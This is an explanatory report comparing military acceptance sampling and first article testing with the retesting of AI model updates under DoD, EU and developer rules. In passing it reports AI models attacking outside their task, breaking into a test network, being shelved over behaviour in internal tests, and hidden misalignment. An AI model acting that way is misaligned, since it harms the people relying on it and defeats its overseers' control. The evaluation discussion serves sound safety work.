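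Cook (2022) notes in *Military Standard 105* that such rules throw away information, because they depend on whether each lot passed and not on how many units failed. That is true of the rule for tightening inspection, which treats a lot with two defective units in its sample the same as a lot with twenty. But the rule for reduced inspection does count failures, adding up the defective units from the last ten samples.

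Munitions makers still use these rules as set out in ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the civilian standard that succeeded MIL-STD-105 and kept its central tables. GD-OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), which sets conditions for the company's suppliers, allows switching and defines steady production as production with no break longer than 90 days. A long break makes earlier lots weaker evidence because staff, materials or machine settings may have changed. GD-OTS requires suppliers to inspect every unit for critical and safety characteristics, whatever their record.

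Switching rules give suppliers a reason to improve, but buyers still find defects only after production. Walter Shewhart, who studied Western Electric's inspection records from 1924, concluded that past inspection data supported few useful inferences about the future. He proposed making the process itself predictable. Workers take small samples during production and plot the results on a control chart, whose limits show how much variation to expect from chance alone. When a result falls outside the limits, they stop and look for a cause.

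The Department of Defense (1996) issued a new standard, MIL-STD-1916, which encourages contractors to propose process controls in place of prescribed sampling. Its foreword calls process controls and statistical methods the "preferable means" of preventing defects. Contractors who use the standard's sampling plans must apply an acceptance number of zero, which means that a lot passes only if the sample contains no defective units. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the reasoning is that a company committed to continuous improvement wouldn't want a plan that tolerates some level of defects. A lot that passes can still contain defective units. If 5% of the lot is defective, it has an 8% chance of passing when 50 units are tested.

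Ammunition fits this approach less well than most products. The standards organisation ASTM publishes a civilian guide based on MIL-STD-1916, and says the guide's sampling plans aren't intended for destructive tests or for products that the supplier can't sort one by one after a lot fails. In those cases, the contract or product specification has to set the plan.

### Skipping lots

Reduced inspection still tests a few units from every lot, but skip-lot sampling, which Dodge introduced in 1955, lets a buyer accept whole lots untested from a supplier with a good record. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990), a history of the method, calls these plans SkSP-2. The buyer tests every lot until *i* lots in a row have passed, then tests each later lot with probability *f*. If a lot fails, the buyer goes back to testing every lot.

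When quality is constant, it is possible to calculate how much testing this saves. If *P* is the probability that a lot passes its test, the share of lots that the buyer tests in the long run is

*f*/(*f* + (1 − *f*) × *P*^*i*)

Suppose the buyer uses the plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 1, tests every lot until six in a row pass (*i* = 6), and then tests one lot in ten (*f* = 0.1). If 1% of units are defective, the buyer tests only 16% of lots. If 5% are defective, the buyer tests more than 99%, because any six lots have only about one chance in 2,000 of all passing. Skipping therefore adds almost nothing to the risk from a consistently bad supplier. It adds more to the risk from a mediocre one, raising the share of lots that the buyer accepts from 74% to 89% when 2% of units are defective.

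*MIL-M-81392(AS)*, a military product specification, requires one set of tests for the first two production lots and then for only one randomly chosen lot in every five. The other lots follow a different plan. If a lot fails a test, the next lot must also pass that test. DLA Troop Support, which buys rations for the US military, has a procedure for skipping its own inspections of the finished product and relying on results from the contractor, whose checks are not reduced.

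### A simulation of ammunition testing

US Army policy requires a test sample from every lot of ammunition. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) examines whether a factory making small-calibre rounds could safely skip testing some lots. Boarnet and Powell object that SkSP-2 uses the same inspection fraction *f* no matter how close recent results were to the limit. In their method, the probability of skipping a lot depends on the current estimate of quality and on how recent the evidence is.

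The estimate is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible shares of defective rounds. Its shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*, which are roughly the numbers of rounds that have passed and failed. Both start at 1. In the standard version, the counts add up over time, so a result from years ago weighs as much as one from yesterday. Boarnet and Powell instead multiply both numbers by 0.8 after each lot before adding the new results.

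| Lot | Passed | Failed | *α* | *β* | Estimated share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 41 | 11 | 21% |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 81.8 | 9.8 | 11% |
| 3 | skipped | | 65.4 | 7.8 | 11% |
| 4 | skipped | | 52.4 | 6.3 | 11% |
| 5 | 46 | 4 | 87.9 | 9.0 | 9% |

After lot 2, for example, *α* is 0.8 × 41 + 49 = 81.8. The skipped lots leave the estimate at 11% but increase its standard deviation from 3.2 to 4.0 percentage points. After enough skipped lots in a row, the estimate becomes too uncertain for the method to allow another skip. A result also loses weight once newer ones arrive, and ten lots later it has about a tenth of its original weight.

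The buyer sets *R*, the largest acceptable probability that the next lot is both bad and accepted. A lot is bad if its share of defective rounds is above an agreed limit. Let *b* be the estimated probability that the next lot is bad, and *m* the probability that it is bad but would pass a test anyway. If the factory skips the lot with probability *s*, the total risk is

*b* × *s* + *m* × (1 − *s*)

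Setting this equal to *R* gives *s* = (*R* − *m*)/(*b* − *m*). For example, if *b* = 15%, *m* = 4% and *R* = 10%, the factory can skip the next lot with 55% probability. If *b* is below *R*, the factory can skip the lot without exceeding the limit. If *m* is above *R*, the risk exceeds the limit even if the factory tests every lot.

Boarnet and Powell simulated this new method, SkSP-2 and every-lot testing on several patterns of production quality. When quality was stable and good, SkSP-2 reduced the average number of tests by 71% to 87%, depending on its settings, and the new method reduced it by 51% to 77%. This simulation contained no bad lots, so neither method could accept one. Skipping tests also helped the producer, because every test risks rejecting a good lot. Every-lot testing wrongly rejected 4.4% of lots, while SkSP-2 wrongly rejected only 0.6% with the settings that required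 the fewest tests.

The results were much worse when quality varied unpredictably from lot to lot. Every-lot testing accepted 30% of the bad lots, because a sample from a lot just over the limit often looks fine. The skip-lot methods accepted 55% to 85%. The worst result came from Boarnet and Powell's own method with *R* set at 10%.

The table compares two of the rules on three patterns. In the gradual pattern, quality drifts over time with some random variation, and in the sudden pattern, it jumps between steady levels. The last column gives the calculated number of bad lots a factory would accept if it skipped the same share of lots at random.

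| Quality | Rule | Tests saved | Bad lots accepted, testing every lot | Bad lots accepted, using the rule | Bad lots accepted, skipping at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | SkSP-2 (*i* = 6, *f* = 0.1) | 70% | 30% | 80% | 79% |
| | New method (*R* = 1%) | 55% | 30% | 71% | 69% |
| Gradual | SkSP-2 (*i* = 6, *f* = 0.1) | 37% | 16% | 20% | 47% |
| | New method (*R* = 1%) | 23% | 16% | 17% | 35% |
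| Sudden | SkSP-2 (*i* = 6, *f* = 0.1) | 60% | 2% | 5% | 61% |
| | New method (*R* = 1%) | 48% | 2% | 3% | 49% |

Past lots reduce the need for testing only to the extent that they predict the next one. When quality varied unpredictably, both rules did no better than random skipping, because six good lots in a row did not make the next one more likely to be good. When quality changed gradually or suddenly, neighbouring lots were usually alike. A failed test was then a sign that the next lots would be bad too, and the factory, following the rules, resumed testing in time to catch most of them.

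A buyer can't rely on the risk limit they set when that condition fails. The new method's 1% limit applies to the chance that a lot is both bad and accepted. In the unpredictable case, the method accepted 71% of the bad lots, so it would have stayed within the limit only if fewer than about one lot in 70 was bad. The method calculates the risk from its own estimate of quality, which is based on a decaying average that assumes recent lots resemble the next.

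These simulations used invented patterns, and Boarnet and Powell suggest repeating them with a factory's historical test data. They also advise against skipping any lots if accepting even a few more bad ones could seriously harm the soldiers who use the ammunition. Before skipping lots, a factory needs to know how its quality varies from one lot to the next, which it can learn only by testing every lot for a period.

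## How model updates differ from production lots in defence procurement

An updated model differs from a new lot of ammunition in most of the respects that sampling theory depends on. The two can look alike to an army buying them because, in both cases, the supplier and product name haven't changed and the last delivery passed its tests.

| | Lot of ammunition | Version of a model |
|---|---|---|
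| Population | The rounds in the lot | The requests that users may send |
| What testers sample | Rounds | Requests, in the form of test items |
| Main sources of variation | Materials, tools and workmanship | Differences between requests, and randomness in the answers |
| What one failure means | That round was defective | Every copy is liable to fail on the same kind of request |
| What changes in the next batch | The individual rounds, built to the same design | The design itself |

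### Identical copies and varying requests

If the Army installs one set of weights on 1,000 identical laptops, running the same prompt on 50 of them is no more informative than running it 50 times on one. Firing 50 rounds from an ammunition lot, however, shows how much the rest of the lot may vary, because the factory made each round separately.

Identical copies of a model also fail together. If 10% of the rounds in a large lot are duds, scattered at random, a soldier who fires three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three duds. If a model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, three laptops running it have a 10% chance of all failing a question picked at random. Random word choice makes the copies' answers differ a little, but they still tend to get the same questions wrong.

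One use of a model differs from the next mainly in the request. If testers draw 50 requests at random from those that soldiers send, they can use the ammunition plan from the previous section and accept the version if at most one answer is wrong. The plan's error rates stay the same, but they apply only to requests to this version.

Drawing requests at random is harder than drawing rounds from a crate, because next year's requests don't exist yet and an opponent may choose some of them. An opponent who discovers the 2% of requests a model gets wrong can send only those.

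Performance between tested cases is also harder to infer for a machine learning model than for a physical system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, points out that a physical system's performance usually changes smoothly within known limits. Engineers also know from physics where to expect abrupt changes, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning mostly lacks such a theory, so a model can handle two similar requests correctly and fail on a third that lies between them.

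### An update changes the design

A factory builds rounds to a drawing, and a round is defective if it departs from that drawing. A model has no separate drawing because its weights are both the design and the product, and each copy reproduces any faults exactly.

An update replaces those weights, usually because the developer has changed the data or the training method. Even training again with the same data and method can produce a different design. In its manual on testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, DoD (2024) tells testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training on the same inputs will produce different models.

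In one respect, evidence about a model lasts longer than evidence about ammunition. Ammunition deteriorates in storage, but according to the guidebook, software does not wear out. So a result for a snapshot can hold for as long as the snapshot is in use, provided the serving stack and the kinds of request stay the same.

### First article testing

US government buyers have a separate procedure for checking a new or changed design before they accept production units. It is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. According to FAR's *Subpart 9.3* (2026), its purpose is to ensure that a contractor can supply a product that meets all the contract's requirements. It works roughly as follows:

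1. The contracting officer weighs the cost and delay of a test against the risk of going without one, and considers cheaper ways to ensure quality.
2. The solicitation states which characteristics the first article must have and which tests it must pass.
3. The contractor or the government runs the tests.
4. The contracting officer notifies the contractor in writing that the government has approved, conditionally approved or disapproved the article.

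A contractor that buys materials or starts production before the first article is approved normally does so at its own risk. The approved article can also serve as the standard for later production.

The government may ask for a new test even if it has bought the product before. The table lists the situations in which a test "may be appropriate" under the regulation, and the closest counterpart to each for a model.

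| Reason for a first article test | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| The contractor hasn't supplied the product to the government before | A first purchase from a developer |
| Processes or specifications have changed | New weights, lower precision or a new system prompt |
| Production stopped for an extended period | Repeating a fine-tune a year later with newer software and different staff |
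| The product developed a problem in use | A serious error or security incident |
| The contract specifies performance | A contract that says what the model must do, but not how to train it |
| Later production needs a standard to follow | A tested snapshot that serves as the baseline for later versions |

The second row describes nearly every model update. First article testing is therefore a better guide than lot sampling to when a buyer should retest. Under first article testing, a change in design or process is a reason for a new test, while under a sampling plan, a run of good lots is a reason to test less.

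Approval also carries over more reliably to copies of a model than to new lots of a cartridge. After approving the first cartridges, the buyer still has to sample each lot in case the factory departs from the design. Copies of approved weights are identical unless something corrupts or alters them, which a cryptographic hash can reveal. If the hash matches, the buyer needs to check only the serving stack and the hardware.

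The comparison is less useful for deciding how to test. A contract can specify a cartridge's dimensions and muzzle velocity, but it can't list the right answer to every request a soldier might make. A first article test of a model therefore has to use a sample of requests, which brings back sampling error.

The regulation also lets buyers waive the test when the contractor has already delivered "identical or similar" supplies that the government accepted. A waiver is reasonable for an identical snapshot on the same serving stack. Similarity is a poor reason to waive the test for a new version, since even a close successor can do worse on some questions, as GPT-5.5 reliably did compared with GPT-5.4.

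The biggest obstacle to first article testing of AI models is an exception for commercial goods. Under the FAR, contracts for products normally sold in the commercial market usually don't require the test. If contracting officers applied that exception to AI, they would skip the test for most of the chatbots and coding models the government buys. The exception makes sense for a product that other customers have used for years, but a model released last month has no such record, and few commercial customers use it to analyse intelligence or run it over a jammed military network.

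### When lot statistics do apply

Lot sampling is useful when one process turns out many separate units that can differ by chance. Some AI systems come close to this.

A contractor might repeat one fine-tuning recipe for hundreds of military bases, using a new random seed each time. The resulting models would differ by chance, much as rounds of ammunition do and as the Canadian researchers' fine-tunes did across five seeds. Lot statistics would apply only if the parent model, data and training software stayed the same, and if testers chose the fine-tunes at random and set a pass mark for each. If each base added its own data, the fine-tunes would no longer share a design.

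The number of fine-tunes tested would matter as much as the number of questions. If five randomly chosen fine-tunes all passed, up to 45% of the rest could still fail, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% of a large group would pass, the contractor would need to test 29 randomly chosen fine-tunes and have all of them pass. Testing every fine-tune that will enter service is simpler, unless there are too many.

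Endpoints that serve the same weights can also form a lot, because they don't always give the same answers, as the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints found. Suppose the Army has 400 servers and 20 have a fault. If testers check 50 at random and accept the group only if all 50 are sound, they will miss the fault about 6% of the time. This figure holds only if they have a complete list of servers, the test reliably detects the fault on any one of them, and the faults last. If the frequency of faults changes from hour to hour, as with the routing fault in Anthropic's service, testers also have to sample at different times.

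The closest match to a production lot is hardware with an embedded model. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drones that use a language model to turn text messages into commands. The drones' radios, cameras and batteries vary as other manufactured parts do, so ordinary lot sampling works for those parts.

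Testers then have to separate hardware faults from faults in the weights. If a drone misunderstands a command, they can repeat the command on several others. A failure on only one drone suggests a defective unit, which they can count under the sampling plan. If all the drones fail, the design is probably at fault, and replacing the lot with another that has the same weights won't help. After a later update, the evidence about how well the drones follow commands no longer holds, though the evidence about their radios does. The operational-test manual adds that compressing or converting a model for a different platform can affect its performance.

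A run of small updates is harder to treat as a series of lots, because the unit is then a whole version and each release adds only one observation. The developer would have to keep its process stable, and testers would have to run the same test on every release. The skip-lot plan in the previous section required six passes in a row before the buyer could skip any tests. At the pace of Google's Gemini Flash releases from 3.5 to 3.8, six releases would take about half a year. Even then, six passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among later releases from the same process.

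Six passes are also of little use if later versions can behave very differently, as GPT-6 Astra did in the British tests for attacks outside a model's task. Skip-lot rules for ammunition likewise did no better than random skipping when quality varied unpredictably.

### Pentagon guidance on changed models

The February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. In it, DoD says that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests to the judgements that buyers and engineers need. It says this adds to other difficulties, such as models' sensitivity to small changes in their input.

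Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has stopped working. For systems that keep learning in use, the guidebook says that regression tests must cover worst-case as well as average performance. The same reasoning applies when a supplier replaces a model. Suppose an update raises a target-recognition system's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95% to 97%. Testers then look for small alterations, such as a shadow or a patch of mud, that make the system mistake a truck for a tank. They find one for 5% of the photographs with the old version and 30% with the new one. The update would still pass a regression test that measured only average accuracy.

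Average and worst-case performance need different methods. A planned set of test conditions can measure the average. For the worst cases, the guidebook recommends searches in which each result determines what the testers try next. The old version's worst cases are therefore a useful place to start, but testers have to search again on the new version.

An update can also undermine unchanged parts of a system. The guidebook describes designs in which a monitor switches, moment by moment, between a machine-learning model and a simpler, more dependable one. Testers must verify that the monitor detects when the main model is unreliable. A monitor tuned to the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's, so it needs retesting too.

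The December 2024 operational-test manual goes further by requiring programme managers to set criteria for when a system already in service needs new tests, and to monitor for changes in its design or environment. Test plans must state how often developers train the models, what regression tests follow, and how changes in performance relate to earlier testing. Test organisations must also support reverting to an earlier version if the new one causes problems. With a commercial model, this is possible only if the supplier still offers the old version or the government has its own copy.

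The manual also requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that grows over time. Keeping it secret prevents suppliers from training for the test. As the set grows, testers should compare two versions only on items that both have answered, as with any revised benchmark.

These rules are closer to first article testing than to lot sampling, since a change prompts the buyer to ask which tests to repeat. However, DoD explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning from the manual until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion covers large language models, the models that suppliers replace most often. The guidebook discusses generative AI, but describes its testing as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions.

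Lanus and colleagues, whose research DoD funded, suggest continuous testing for language models that an agency develops itself, periodic testing for commercial models that it fine-tunes, and a single acceptance test for commercial models that it uses unchanged. One acceptance test may be enough for a snapshot that stays on a drone for years, but it isn't enough for a commercial service whose model changes every few months, unless the agency treats each new version as a new purchase.

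Programme offices get little guidance on when to retest a model. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning steps of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The rules consistently supported delivering software in stages and general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no direction on what should trigger retraining, how to trace a model's origins, and what to do when performance drifts. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but programme offices would have to find and interpret it themselves.

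The study compares documents and does not examine what real programmes do in practice. An experienced programme office may already have good retesting rules, but Lugo and Davis are concerned that another office could read the same documents and adopt much weaker rules.

### Audit findings and cuts to oversight

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's test policies in *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025). The report covers weapon systems in general, not AI models. It compares the policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout.

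The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but those for the two processes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. DoD agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Repeated testing is particularly relevant to model updates because a programme that tests in cycles can include a new version in the next round. If the programme instead plans one large test at the end of development, it has no obvious place for a version that arrives a month later.

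GAO based its review on policies because test guidance is generally not binding. Neither of the two Pentagon documents sets requirements for language models, since the manual's requirements exclude generative AI and the guidebook that discusses it is only guidance.

GAO describes two decisions that could support the view that the Pentagon has cut testing too far. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office that oversees operational testing to drop work that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. That office also wrote the AI manual, so the cuts may delay the manual's promised extension to generative AI. In November, a second memorandum required the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements as part of a wider effort to field weapons faster.

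GAO didn't assess the effects of the November changes, which came after it had sent its draft report to the department. It mainly criticised the timing of traditional testing, which it found reveals problems late and does little to speed up development, although it helps soldiers understand a weapon's limits. That finding supports changing how the Pentagon tests, but it doesn't show that less oversight would produce better tests.

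### New models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's leaders that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War (2026)), issued under the department's new secondary name, directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes this requirement as an express directive.

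The memorandum requires the ability to deploy within 30 days, which is not the same as requiring every user to switch. But it lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to fielding, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. A programme manager who wants more time to test a new version may therefore have to justify the delay.

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delaying an update can indeed do harm. Suppose a model handles 10,000 routine requests a day and gets 5% wrong, while its successor would get 4% wrong. Delaying the successor by 30 days would result in 3,000 extra mistakes. If the delay has a one in 50 chance of preventing a serious new fault, it is worthwhile only if that fault would do at least as much harm as 150,000 routine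 mistakes.

That favours speed for drafting emails or summarising public documents, where a fault that harmful is unlikely. It doesn't settle whether speed should take priority in choosing targets, where one error can kill people. The memorandum sets the same 30-day goal for both kinds of work. Its projects range from general AI access for three million military and civilian staff to agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes attacks.

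The memorandum also proposes giving models to operators and collecting feedback "within days not years". This feedback comes from real requests, which a benchmark may not represent well, but it detects rare failures slowly. If 1,000 trial uses produce no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If three million people each made one request a day, that would be up to 9,000 serious failures daily.

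Faster testing could reduce the conflict between these aims. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks, in a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness should work with any supplier's model and automatically take in and evaluate new models. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the announcement as calling for "continuously assessing new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released".

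This would amount to a rapid first article test for each version. Detecting a two-point change takes 2,500 items, and an automated harness could probably run them on both the old and new versions well within 30 days. The agencies also want automated attacks on the models, simulated network failures, and benchmarks that suppliers can't easily game. These tests would cover some of the worst cases that average scores miss.

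Other parts of the request are harder to automate. The agencies want to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. An analyst who has learned to catch the old version's typical errors may overlook the new version's, especially if the new errors are more convincing. Testing for this takes analysts' time with every update, so the Pentagon may have to reserve such trials for its riskiest uses.

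The harness should also run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on systems with no outside connection. That requirement became more pressing in May 2026, when the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A classified network has its own serving stack, so a score from a company's public service may not apply to the same model there. The 30 days start when the model becomes public, so any time the company spends installing it on a classified network reduces the time left to test it there.

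## Rules for reusing old results and for retesting

A buyer with 30 days to deploy a new model can't repeat every test, and neither can a developer that releases a version every month. Both need a rule for deciding which old results they can reuse. Regulators and developers have written several, but most don't specify how much worse a new version may be or how certain the tester has to be. Statisticians have a standard way of setting both, which they developed for drug trials.

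### Showing that a new version is no worse

Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that the old result still holds, though testers often conclude that it does. A small test usually misses a real difference, so a rule that accepted this finding would make old results easier to keep by testing less. Suppose an update lowers a model's true score by 4 points and 13% of items flip, as in the earlier examples. A company that tests both versions on 100 items will find no significant difference about 80% of the time.

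A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a certain margin, and gives up that assumption only if the data contradict it:

1. Set the margin before testing, for example 2 points.
2. Run both versions on the same items, and calculate the change in score and its paired standard error.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the change. The result is the one-sided 95% lower bound.
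4. Accept the new version only if the lower bound is above −2.

Say the new version scores 0.5 points lower on the company's 500 items, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The lower bound is

−0.5 − 1.645 × 1.6 = −3.1 points

The 0.5-point drop is far from significant, but the new version still fails the test because the true loss could be as large as 3 points. The company has too little data to tell whether the new version is worse.

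With 500 items, the new version would have to score at least 0.6 points higher than the old one to pass. A version that is exactly as good would manage that only about 35% of the time. To give such a version an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *v*/*M*²

items, where *M* is the margin and *v* is the variance of the item differences. With 13% flips and a 2-point margin, that is about 2,000 items. If the new version is really half a point worse, which the company would accept, it needs about 3,600.

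An equivalence test covers changes in both directions, and the two versions pass only if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Here the interval runs from −3.1 to +2.1 points, so it extends past the margin at both ends. Someone buying a chatbot has no reason to reject an improvement, so they can use the non-inferiority test. For an LLM judge, a shift in either direction makes old and new grades hard to compare, so the study of Brazilian essays tested for equivalence.

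Losses can also build up over a series of updates. If each of five updates lowers the score by 1.5 points and the company compares each version only with the one before, all five could pass a test that allows a drop of up to 2 points, although the total loss is 7.5 points. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. The company can guard against it by also comparing each new version with the original, using stored answers if the original is no longer available.

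### Who sets the margin

The margin depends on how much harm is tolerable, which is not a statistical question. If a service like GOV.UK Chat answered 10,000 questions a day, a 2-point margin would allow 200 more wrong answers daily. The organisation accountable to the service's users should decide whether that is acceptable. A developer benefits from a wide margin, and anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can pick one that the new version meets.

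In drug trials, researchers usually base the margin, which is how much worse a new drug can be than the old one and still pass, on how much better the old drug is than a placebo. This prevents a new drug from passing if it loses most of that benefit. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. By the same reasoning, a 14-point margin would be too large because the next version could lose the entire gain and still pass, and even a 7-point margin would let it lose half.

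The average change can stay within the margin even if the model does much worse on the questions that matter most, because gains elsewhere can cancel out the loss. The company can set a separate margin for those questions, but the test may have too few of them to check it. If 50 questions are about emergency payments, the standard error on them is about 5 points. Even if the score on them didn't change, the lower bound on the change would be about −8 points. Ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 2,000 questions on emergency payments.

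Setting a separate margin for each of many subjects would also reject good versions. If an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten independent subjects, it has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten. A workable compromise is to set a margin for the total score and add a few critical questions that the new version must answer correctly in every one of many repeats. This guards against regressions on those questions but provides only weak evidence about similar ones.

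### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Its section on these risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The provider can avoid some outside scrutiny if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model.

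The reference model must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The provider must also know enough about it and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies, one risk at a time, if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
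- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

| Requirement | Other models | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Yes, unless the provider can't find qualified ones | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| Report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months | Yes, for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
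| Published summary of the report | If needed to assess or reduce the risks | No |

The provider still has to evaluate the new model, but it does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. It also has to give the AI Office a justification for the comparison. The public may not see any of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code for requiring providers to publish so little (CSET, 2025).

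The Code asks providers to show that capability hasn't gone up, which would require an upper bound on the increase, but it doesn't specify one. A provider could interpret "within a negligible margin of error" as "no significant increase", which would reward providers for running small tests. But the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement error. If the new model scores 0.5 points higher with a standard error of 1.6, the true increase could be as large as 3.1 points. On the stricter reading, the provider would have to show that an increase of that size is harmless.

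The exemption assumes that a model is no more dangerous than its predecessor if it does no better on short capability tests and has no known new problems. That is reasonable for harms that require great skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, while the more capable Astra models did so routinely. But if a model and its predecessor both score close to 100% on the short tests, their equal scores are weak evidence that they are equally skilled.

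The assumption is weaker for harms that depend on how a model behaves. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and in the 2025 attack competition, capability had little to do with how well models resisted attacks. The Code's exemption excludes models with known changes of this kind, but a provider that tests refusals poorly may not know about them. Outside evaluators might notice the changes, but the exemption removes the requirement to involve them.

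If a provider later learns that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, it has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash in less than six months, so several models could depend on a comparison that is no longer valid.

The Code is stricter about changes to a model already on the market. The provider must update its report if it has reason to believe its safety justification no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, new uses and serious incidents. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new full assessment before offering the changed model.

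These duties apply only to material changes, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for them, so an update that changes 5% of answers might be material for one provider and not for another. The Code does require each provider to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Ordinary benchmark reports could include a similar list. GDS, for instance, could have stated that its 90% figure would no longer apply after a change of model, a new system prompt or a large shift in the questions people ask.

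Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at points they choose themselves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests testing whenever effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover who is responsible for a model after someone changes it. A provider's later versions count as the same model if they come from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this applies regardless of how much computation the update uses. Updates are not exempt from testing, since the duty to assess risks continues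 for as long as the model is in use.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't estimate the original computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

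Hardly any fine-tune comes close to even a third of 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word), so one pass through 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with a model of 8 billion weights, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A third of 10²³ is more than 250,000 times as much.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as intentional, since the Commission wants fine-tuners to become providers only in exceptional cases. The threshold is a defensible way to assign legal duties because it spares thousands of small companies from obligations meant for the largest developers.

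However, a fine-tune below the threshold may not behave like its parent. The fine-tune in the example above is roughly as large as the one on ordinary questions that made Qwen3-8B's answers much less safe. The amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's refusals change, because the change depends heavily on what the training examples contain. Orrick describes the threshold as only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission may have room to treat a smaller change as significant.

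### Developers' own triggers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes its main risk assessment, a Risk Report covering all its public models, every three to six months rather than at each release. It expects to analyse similar models together. A new public model gets a separate risk analysis at release only if Anthropic considers it "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. For models used only internally, a separate analysis is required if certain risks increase significantly, and Anthropic then has 30 days to publish it.

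Other releases still come with a system card, but the policy is based on the assumption that the full risk analysis can wait several months if a model isn't much more capable. That assumption is safer for what a model can do than for how it will behave. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests, and a trigger based only on capability could miss a similar problem.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments for why severe hidden misalignment is unlikely to pervade its current models, and one of them is experience with previous Anthropic models. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Experience with earlier models is therefore better evidence about a minor update than about a much larger model. For a much larger model, Anthropic has to rely more on the other three arguments, which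 include tests of the current models.

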